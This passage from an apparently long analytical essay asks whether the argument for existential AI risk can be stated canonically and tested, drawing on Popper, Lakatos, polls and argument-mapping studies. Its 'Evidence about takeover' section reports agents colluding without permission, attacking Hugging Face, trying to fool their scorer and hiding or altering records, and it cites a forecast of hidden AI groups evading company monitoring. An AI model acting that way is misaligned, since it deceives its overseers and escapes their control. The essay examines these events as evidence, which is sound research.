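In the bottom row, the critic is right about takeover, but for a reason that also makes misuse more likely. Better alignment might be such a reason. The total should then fall by less than it otherwise would.

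A proponent whose estimate does not fall at all should give the critic a reason. To keep the total at 18.8 per cent without takeover, someone who had a closed list would have to add unlisted routes with a combined chance of exactly 10 per cent, the same as takeover had. Without an explanation, the person seems to have chosen the total first and adjusted the parts to fit.

The proponent may have a good explanation. They may never have thought a takeover likely, and mentioned it only because other people did. Or the slower routes may become more likely once takeover is ruled out, because in some futures AI would have seized power before people could lose their influence gradually. Either explanation is more convincing if the proponent gave it before the critic succeeded.

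If a named route fails, that may also be a reason to lower the estimate for unnamed ones. If people have proposed several routes and each has looked much less likely after careful study, their sense that there must be others deserves less trust. A danger that nobody had listed would be a reason to raise the estimate.

### Additions that predict and additions that rescue

Proponents may also respond to a refutation by adding a route. Popper allowed scientists to revise a theory after a failed prediction, as long as the revision led to new predictions that could also fail. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, applied a similar test to a whole series of revisions. He called a series progressive if the changes predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained away what had already gone wrong.

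In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Some of them proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. The astronomers could also have saved Newton's theory by proposing an undetectable influence, but no observation could have tested that proposal.

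Gradual disempowerment could be a progressive addition to the case. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' share of income should fall as AI takes their jobs, and governments should become less responsive to their citizens. Someone who believes only in takeover has no particular reason to expect either change, so the argument yields new predictions. It will count as progressive in Lakatos's full sense only if some of them come true.

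By comparison, the reply that a friendly-seeming AI may only be pretending fits any amount of good behaviour. It therefore predicts nothing new unless its defenders also say when the pretence should end or what researchers should find if they could read the system's internal workings. But the reply isn't necessarily a rescue, because Bostrom described this possibility, which he called the treacherous turn, in 2014, well before there were helpful chatbots to explain away. It would be a rescue for someone who had first predicted that such chatbots would be openly hostile.

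Critics can also add claims to rescue their position. In the discussion described below, a defender of MIRI complained that people who used to say AGI was not coming, and would not kill everyone if it did, now accept that it is coming but call the claim that it will kill everyone unfalsifiable. If the same people made both claims, they should explain how their mistake about AGI affects the rest of what they believe.

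### A property of one theory or a comparison of two

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy to go with its turn from technical research to policy and public warnings. In the discussion that followed, Matthew Barnett made an early version of the untestability charge that appears in the essay by Barnett and colleagues. He thought anyone whose model supports claims as sweeping as MIRI's should also be able to use it to predict something people can check beforehand.

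Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, asked whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said he would not, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his own views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. So a critic may find one person's view of the danger testable and another person's similar view untestable, depending on what else each person has claimed.

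After talking to Barnett in person, Kokotajlo argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He thinks people who call theory X unfalsifiable can only mean that it makes the same predictions as some rival, Y, in which case Y is just as unfalsifiable. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful one make the same predictions until it is too late, that is unfortunate for humanity, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer the hopeful theory. People who prefer it need some other reason, such as thinking it more probable to begin with.

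In another discussion, a defender of pessimistic views gave the example of a dog sitting in a burning room. If one person expects the fire to grow and kill the dog and another expects it to go out, they will soon find out who is right. But a third person may agree that the fire will grow and think that the dog will somehow survive. Events will match both the first and the third person's expectations until the very end.

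One participant in the discussion with Barnett objected that Kokotajlo was changing the definition of "falsifiable". In the usual sense, a theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it. For example, if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he won't return, but if he didn't, that would not refute the theory that he will. One theory can therefore be falsifiable while its rival is not, and Barnett had used the word in a standard way.

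Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects Jesus to return must give some probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day without a return is slight evidence against the theory. He added that even the leading theories of cosmology would be unfalsifiable on the usual definition, because they give a tiny probability to almost any observation.

The participant was right about the usual meaning, which is also Popper's. Kokotajlo's version is more useful for deciding how worried to be, because that depends on whether new evidence favours one theory over another. But it does not fully answer Barnett. If a pessimistic theory and a hopeful one have predicted the same things so far, near-certainty about the pessimistic one cannot come from what has happened. It must come from the arguments for that theory, and Barnett considers them weak.

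Kokotajlo did think that asking who makes testable claims helps in deciding whom to trust. Fortune-tellers avoid predictions that might embarrass them, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By this standard, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. He also thought that he and Barnett probably both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

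### What people can predict before the end

Some participants also disputed whether a person can know how things will end without knowing anything distinctive about the years before. One pointed out that a forecast of the climate in 2100 almost always includes the climate in 2040 and 2070, even though it doesn't include next week's weather. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Another participant offered Leonardo da Vinci as a counterexample. He guessed from watching birds that people would be able to fly, long before anyone had a working machine.

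Leonardo's reasoning was good evidence that human flight was possible, but he could not have used it to predict a date or to justify a 90 per cent chance of flight within his lifetime. Barnett drew a similar distinction. He accepted that superintelligence is physically possible and could be dangerous, but not that doom in this century is more than 80 per cent likely unless the world pauses. Someone who makes the confident claim should be able to predict more about the next few years than someone who makes only the modest one.

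A further argument was that MIRI's views must have been testable all along. MIRI's researchers seem to have become more pessimistic over time. If what they observed made them more pessimistic, then some other observation would have made them less so. Another participant answered that people can also change their minds by reasoning, as a mathematician does after finding a proof. But when the reason for a change is something that happened, the argument holds. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that a person might have after seeing the evidence:

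P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, if it does not).

Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and would raise it to 30 per cent after a certain kind of AI incident. If they give the incident a 50 per cent chance, they must lower their estimate to 10 per cent when it doesn't happen. If they give it only a 10 per cent chance, they should lower their estimate only to about 18.9 per cent. Good behaviour may therefore count for much less than bad behaviour, as long as the bad behaviour was unexpected.

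If someone was already 90 per cent sure that an incident would happen, seeing it can raise their estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to at most about 22. So a person who says "we always expected this" can't also treat the incident as a strong reason to become more worried.

### Evidence about takeover

In July 2026, during a test of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, some of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

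OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They organised large projects to fool the program that would score their work, and they looked for ways to change the records of what they had done. Early reports said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

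Agents acted against their developer's intentions, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they had done. This supports several steps in the argument for takeover. It is also evidence against the hope that systems running separately will stay separate and fail one at a time. But Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' main aim as getting a passing score, which is far more limited than wanting to rule the world.

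The incident fits at least two theories. Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier. A commenter suggested that the problem might be simpler, because communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task.

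Some details fit the simpler theory less well. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. However, some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Observing agents when nobody was scoring them would be more informative. If they still broke the rules together, the simpler theory would need another way to explain their behavior.

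At the end of August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of AI systems running inside an AI company. This is the kind of new prediction Lakatos wanted, but it will be hard to check. Agents might be able to do this without doing it, and she warns that future groups could hide their tracks better, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence against her prediction. A controlled exercise in which agents try to get past a company's monitoring would be a better test.

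The evidence about motives is also weaker than the evidence about what happened. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to about a week of the agents' activity. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to other AI systems. Wijk told the newspaper that these systems were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had also disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale.

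Before the attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had documented 44 other incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to find out what motives lay behind such incidents and how training produced them. Their findings would matter a good deal for takeover. If the behaviour came from rewarding agents for passing tests by any means, and stopped when developers changed the rewards, that would be evidence that people can correct misaligned systems while they are still weak. If the behaviour came back in a better-hidden form, that would be evidence against this.

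### Evidence about misuse

None of this shows much about whether AI would help a person make a biological weapon. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that bears directly on that question. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The participants then attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. Earlier studies had compared written plans, but this one measured what people could do in a laboratory.

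About four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five people with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

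Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished.

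The trial mainly tests the premise that AI will greatly widen access to dangerous technologies, and only for beginners using models now more than a year old. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models, and newer models might help beginners more. The trial also doesn't test whether AI will speed up the discovery of new weapons or whether anyone would use them. Somebody who had expected the models to make a large difference should still lower their estimate for misuse. In the example, lowering it from 5 to 4 per cent would bring the total from 18.8 to 17.9 per cent, with the figures for takeover and gradual disempowerment unchanged.

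It would be valuable to repeat the trial with current models. If beginners still did no better, the worry about access would weaken further. If many more of them succeeded, critics could no longer rely on the 2026 result, and defenders of the misuse argument would have evidence that did not depend on theories about AI's goals.

### Evidence about gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is harder to test with a single experiment, because it concerns whole societies over many years. People can instead measure whether human influence declines over time, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to do so. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national income alongside the shares of labour and capital, and how many major company decisions AI systems make. For the state, they suggest measuring how complicated laws have become and how large a part AI plays in making and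 applying them.

Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to use, since statisticians already publish it. In the United States it stayed stable for a long time, through electrification, computers and the decline of farm work, which is some evidence against the idea that machines steadily push people out of the economy. But this stability doesn't contradict Kulveit and colleagues if AI can't yet do most of the work that displaced workers would move to.

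A fall in labour's share would not prove the argument right either. It could happen because companies moved factories abroad or because a few firms came to dominate their markets. People could also lose their wages but keep their political influence, for example by voting for generous payments from taxes on AI profits. Or a country could protect jobs by law while its government left more and more decisions to AI systems that no minister understood. Labour's share alone is therefore not enough to test the argument. The argument would gain support if labour's share fell first in the industries that used AI most, and if governments then became less responsive to the people who had lost their jobs.

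None of these measures directly shows whether a loss of influence would be permanent. Studying what happens when people try to take back decisions they have delegated to AI would help. If a city stopped using an AI system to allocate housing and its officials could do the work again within a few months, the delegation would have been reversible. If nobody remembered how to do it, or the courts and contractors had come to depend on the system, that would be evidence of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if the system had made good decisions.

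## Whether one statement could serve everyone

Chalmers wanted a canonical source with premises and a conclusion. Other people have set out the case as a short argument, a list, a model of how AI develops or a classification of risks. A canonical statement should match what people worried about AI believe, give critics premises to attack, and cover takeover, gradual disempowerment and misuse. It should also last, so that a critic who spends a year answering it doesn't find that everyone has moved on to a new version.

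Bensinger's and Dung's deductive arguments are good targets for critics, but both are mainly about takeover. Somebody could make a deductive argument cover all three routes by joining them with "or":

1. Unless people change course, AI will lead to a takeover, gradual disempowerment or catastrophic misuse.
2. Any of these would be an existential catastrophe.
3. Therefore, unless people change course, AI will lead to an existential catastrophe.

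The argument is valid, and someone who expects a takeover and thinks AI-made weapons are a fantasy could sign it alongside someone with the opposite opinion. But a critic would learn only that both accept premise 1, not why, and would still have to ask each for an argument.

Deductive arguments can last fairly well. Bensinger defines STEM-level AGI by what it can do, so a new model may make his premises more or less plausible without making their wording obsolete. His evidence for the premises will need updating sooner.

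### A short argument from few assumptions

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that the case for extinction from AI often assumes far too much without stating its assumptions. The paper offers an alternative with two premises. The first is that AI is likely to transform every aspect of life, bringing more change in a short time than humans have seen in their whole existence. The second is that such change is hard to steer precisely, especially when the technology is new and powerful countries, companies, people and AI systems have different goals. The paper concludes that the change could turn out very badly for people.

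This covers every route because it assumes nothing about where the danger comes from. It also leads to some general advice. The author wants governments and AI companies that can respond sensibly to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace, the rule of law, and a way for AI systems and people to make trade agreements that benefit both.

However, the premise about the size of the change assumes a lot, because it requires AI to change the world more than farming, cities and industry did, and to do so quickly. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly would reject it but could still fear a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. The premise about steering is easier to accept but proves less, because people can lack precise control and still avoid disaster, as drivers on icy roads usually do.

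The conclusion is also very modest. The author deliberately makes no claim about how likely extinction is, and finds talk of exact probabilities distracting. But many people disagree about how likely it is. A reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the AI Impacts blog complained that it was unclear whether the arguments were meant to show that a catastrophe is possible or that it is likely. Most of the debates this reader had seen were about whether the risk is below 20 per cent or above 50. The answer affects whether people should work hard on an unlikely threat or take drastic measures soon, and they can't get it from an argument that a catastrophe is merely possible.

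### Ten arguments in one list

Katja Grace and Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* in August 2024 through AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They summarise each argument in a few numbered steps, then give one or more counterarguments. For most, they also name people who have discussed the argument favourably.

| Argument | Main claim | Closest route |
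|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours, and will be good enough at it to gain power | Takeover |
| Second species | People dominate other animals by thinking and coordinating better, and AI will do both better than people | Takeover |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions, so people will leave most decisions to it | Gradual disempowerment |
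| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Gradual disempowerment |
| Human non-alignment | People with far more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic | Misuse, loosely |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will help people develop other dangerous technologies | Misuse |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great harm | Any |
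| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off | Gradual disempowerment or war |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Any |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed groups give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial chance | Any |

The list covers all three routes, but it mixes routes with reasons. Expert opinion, for example, is a reason that could support any of the other nine arguments.

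Human non-alignment is only loosely a case of misuse, because the person who causes the catastrophe may think the result is wonderful. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki version of the same list, gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on policy today. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each could regard the other two futures as a terrible loss.

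The counterarguments give critics a starting point. Against the second species argument, Grace and Young point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not obviously dominate them, and that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out. Against the argument from large impacts, they note that electricity production also has enormous effects, yet nobody calls power companies an existential risk for that reason.

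One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* found its counterarguments consistently weak, as if Grace and Young had not talked to good critics, and supplied stronger counterarguments. One was that AI could make it easier for rival countries to cooperate. Countries might let an AI inspector into their weapons laboratories if they could all examine its design and it reported only treaty violations. That would weaken the argument from multi-agent dynamics, since an arms race is harder to avoid when nobody can check what the others are doing.

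The list may not match what proponents believe. Grace and Young inferred people's support from quotations instead of asking them to sign. Young estimated an 80 per cent chance that each named person would have endorsed the argument at the time. The blog version attaches 20 names to arguments, so by his estimate about four are probably wrong. The post credits the argument from large impacts to Ngo, who listed it in 2019 without necessarily endorsing it.

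The list also needs regular editing. The argument about black boxes refers to "AI systems developed in 2024", and the wiki page shows no edits after August of that year. The counterarguments can become outdated too. The reader who suggested the AI inspector also wrote that contemporary AI was guileless and could not hide what was happening in its weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for ways to change the records of what they had done. The incident doesn't refute the claim about weights, but anyone who now calls such systems guileless would have to explain it.

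### Stages and classes of risk

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum arranges the dangers by the stage of AI development at which they arise:

- **Training** brings misalignment, because developers may produce a system whose goals are bad for people.
- **Deployment** brings misuse, because people can now use the system to build weapons, spread propaganda or watch whole populations.
- **Diffusion**, the spread of AI through society, brings systemic risks. These include gradual disempowerment and wars that escalate too fast for people to stop.

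Competition makes matters worse at every stage. To keep up with its rivals, a company may cut short its safety tests, release a model before it has learned to refuse harmful requests, or stop having people check the model's decisions.

The writer moves from each stage to the next by assuming the earlier problem is solved. If developers can align AI, other people may still misuse it. If there are also good defences against misuse, people may still lose their influence as AI spreads. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks solving alignment would be enough. But it shows only that success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, so a critic who thinks people will probably succeed at all three can accept the whole model.

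The dangers may not arrive in this order either. The writer admits that people might misuse fairly weak systems before anyone trains one that could take over. Companies also train new models while the public uses the old ones, so all three stages can happen at once.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify risks by who or what is mainly responsible. Besides misuse and misalignment, they include systemic risks, which arise from AI's interaction with society without anyone planning them, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI. A separate scale measures severity, from local harms, through catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, to existential risks. Grey and Segerie treat competition, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate as amplifiers that make all the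 risks worse.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an expert panel led by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions. That label is neutral enough for an official document, but it hides a disagreement. MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill people because it works extremely well in pursuit of the wrong goal, not because something in it has broken.

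Neither classification is an argument that the risks are likely. Someone can agree that an AI takeover belongs under misalignment and still think it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Grey and Segerie give evidence that the risks are serious, but it would be just as strong if they had sorted the risks differently.

Their categories help identify who could act. If people are responsible, a government can try to stop them, and if training produced the wrong goals, engineers can change the training. But the categories overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into any one category.

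### How the forms compare

| Form | Do proponents believe it? | Does it give critics premises? | Does it cover the routes? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deductive argument | Those who share its author's main worry do | Yes, several precise ones | Usually takeover only | The wording may, but the evidence needs updating |
| A short argument | Many could, though most believe more | Yes, two broad ones | All, without explaining any | Fairly well |
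| A list with counterarguments | Most accept some of it | Yes, but refuting one argument leaves the others | All three | Only if somebody keeps editing it |
| A model with stages | Many could accept it as an overview | Few | All three | Fairly well, unless the stages merge |
| A classification | Yes, and so can many critics | Almost none | All three | Yes, because it claims so little |

No single statement of the case serves everyone well. Proponents disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, so a statement they all accept has to leave out the details they disagree about, but critics need many of those details to find a mistake.

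A combination would do better than any of the five. A classification could list the routes to catastrophe, with a separate deductive argument for each and a note of which premises the arguments share. Proponents could then sign only the arguments they believe. A critic who refuted the premise about AI's goals, for example, could see which arguments depended on it and who had signed them.

### What persuades people

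Grace and Young also tested how the public responds to their arguments. They ran four polls with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one, and reported the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* They described the work as small and scrappy.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5 to 25 per cent. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Besides the ten arguments, Grace and Young included a control. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

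The average estimate was 24 per cent and the median was 11. After reading an argument, 65 per cent of participants in the main poll gave the same estimate as before, 20 per cent gave a higher one and 15 per cent a lower one. For the ten real arguments, the average rose by about 1.3 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. The arguments ranked roughly as follows by how much they raised people's estimates:

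| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest increase | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, loss of control via speed |
| Middle | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, loss of control via inferiority |
| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics, and the control argument about music |
| Lowest | Expert opinion |

Grace and Young noticed that the highest-ranked arguments are about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, while those about dangerous new agents did less well. But the ranking is weak evidence. If they divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument. At the overall rates, about nine of those readers would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so a few people could have changed an argument's rank.

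The results also depended on whether people answered with buttons or a slider. Those with buttons gave much lower first estimates, perhaps, as Young suggested, because buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. Some of the apparent changes of mind may therefore have been accidental.

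Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In an early poll of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. A commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing one.

A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* on LessWrong pointed out that the argument from expert opinion gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, which may explain its poor result. A participant who had started at 24 per cent could sensibly lower their estimate on learning that experts were less worried. Another reader didn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant, and could think of kinds of disempowerment that would not be particularly bad. Participants may have had the same difficulty,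 in which case some of them were estimating different things.

The control argument had the third-highest rating but was the third worst at raising estimates. A participant who found it compelling may have meant only that AI will contribute to music, which is true. So a high rating doesn't show that people saw a connection between the premises and a threat to humanity.

Grace and Young also asked their readers to vote on whether each argument was compelling. One reader wanted to answer with numbers instead. A change in percentage points depends heavily on where the person starts, since an argument that doubles the odds takes someone from 50 to 67 per cent but only from 99 to 99.5. Asking how much each argument multiplies the odds would avoid this problem, but nobody could multiply the ten answers together to get a total because, as another participant noted, the arguments share evidence.

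Even a large and careful poll could not show which statement is canonical, because the argument that persuades the most people may not be the one its advocates rely on themselves. A father may get his son to wear a bicycle helmet by telling him that racing cyclists wear them, though his own reason is that helmets prevent head injuries. To show that the father was wrong, a critic would have to look at head injuries, even if the boy didn't care about them. Likewise, if the most persuasive argument for catastrophic AI risk became the canonical one, it might be about human non-alignment or catastrophic tools, and a critic could refute it without addressing MIRI's reasons for expecting a takeover.

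### Where speakers start to disagree

Studying what people say when they explain their views is a better way to find out which premises they rely on. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) does this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, company leaders and other public figures. It uses three language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 463 transcripts.

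GPT-4.1 divided the transcripts by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately listed each opinion's conclusion, its premises and the links between them. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a moral judgement, and added any unstated premises that the speaker needed to reach the conclusion. GPT-4.1 then compared and merged their results.

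This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 82 of them about extinction or other existential risk. Truong and colleagues paired each of the 26 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 43 pessimistic ones. They found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs, then used the models to look for the earliest premise on which the two speakers in each pair differed.

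About 37 per cent of these disagreements began with a claim about causes, 27 per cent with a forecast, and 17 per cent with a definition, even though definitions made up less than 4 per cent of the premises. Moral judgements made up 15 per cent of the premises, but only about 1 per cent of the disagreements began with one. A common statement should therefore take particular care to explain how AI would cause a catastrophe and to define its terms. It probably needn't spend long arguing that extinction would be bad.

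One of the largest groups of disputes about causes was over whether the danger comes from people who misuse AI or is inherent in advanced AI. Truong and colleagues doubt that evidence can do much to settle this question, which they connect with a wider disagreement between speakers who see AI as something people design and speakers who expect it to develop properties nobody planned.

But a speaker can argue for more than one source of danger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody can control a superintelligence, and also that malevolent people could use AGI to cause enormous suffering. Yann LeCun, another AI scientist, argued that people can control AI's behaviour through design. If he is right, that answers Yampolskiy's argument about control but not the one about malevolent people, because they might be the ones designing the AI. Evidence can also bear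 on each danger separately, as the laboratory trial with beginners did for misuse.

Truong and colleagues' method joins premises with a plus sign, which can mean either that the conclusion needs all of them or that any one is enough. The models joined Yampolskiy's claims about control, deception and malevolent people this way, so a critic can't tell from the result alone whether he has one argument with many necessary premises or several separate arguments.

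The percentages are also less precise than they look. The same 69 conclusions recur many times across the 1,118 pairs, and podcast guests are not typical of people who worry about AI. The labels can be doubtful too. For example, the models classified LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about whether people can control AI as one about current facts, though it is largely about systems that don't exist yet.

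Almost 96 per cent of the chains of reasoning contained at least one unstated premise, so copying out what proponents have said would not be enough to make a canonical statement. Someone would have to supply the missing premises and then ask the proponents whether they accept them.

### Who could issue it

No organisation speaks for everyone who worries about AI. If MIRI published a canonical statement of its own view, people who mainly fear misuse would have no reason to accept it. AI Impacts could maintain a list of arguments, but the people who made them could still revise them. Bengio's panel has official standing, but it reviews evidence for governments, and experts who disagree about the danger have to be able to work on its text together.

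The closest thing to a joint statement is a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, signed by many AI scientists and company leaders. It calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People with different worries could sign it because it states a conclusion without arguing for it.

In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26 per cent disagreed. The organisation's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons people gave for disagreeing. It found that 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks, and 8.8 per cent expected people to keep AI under control. Others thought different threats were more urgent. These objections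 are to different claims, and the sentence gives no argument for any of those claims, so each signer would have to reply for themselves.

A statement about one route to catastrophe would be easier to issue. People who expect an AI takeover could agree on five or six premises, sign the list publicly, and record who rejects which. They would not need approval from people who worry about weapons. Critics could help with the wording, because they know which sentences are too vague to answer.

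### Separate statements in a common form

Proponents could also give up on a common argument and agree only on a common form for the dated personal statements suggested earlier. In these two invented examples, each person also names an observation that would lower their estimate:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Main route | Takeover | Misuse |
| Total risk | 20% | 20% |
| Most important premise | AI will have goals of its own | AI will let beginners make deadly weapons |
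| Total risk if that premise is false | 6% | 8% |
| What would lower the estimate | Capable agents keep to their instructions even when they believe nobody is checking | Beginners using current models do no better in a laboratory than beginners with only the internet |

If Anna and Ben published only their totals, they would seem to agree. The rest of the table shows that proving AI will never have its own goals would lower Anna's estimate by 14 points and might not change Ben's at all.

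With a hundred such statements, a critic could identify the most widely shared premise and answer it. If most of the statements shared the same few premises, somebody could write those up as a single argument and ask the authors to sign it. That argument would be canonical for the people who signed, and nobody would have to decide in advance who speaks for the field. Each author could update their own statement when AI changed and leave the old version online.

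This would take some work, because Bensinger found that people have trouble identifying the evidence that matters most to them, and the podcast guests left many premises unstated, apparently without noticing. Having a sceptical colleague question each author before publication would help. Some authors may be unable to name any observation that would lower their estimate. They should write that down too, so that critics know to challenge the premises instead of waiting for new evidence.
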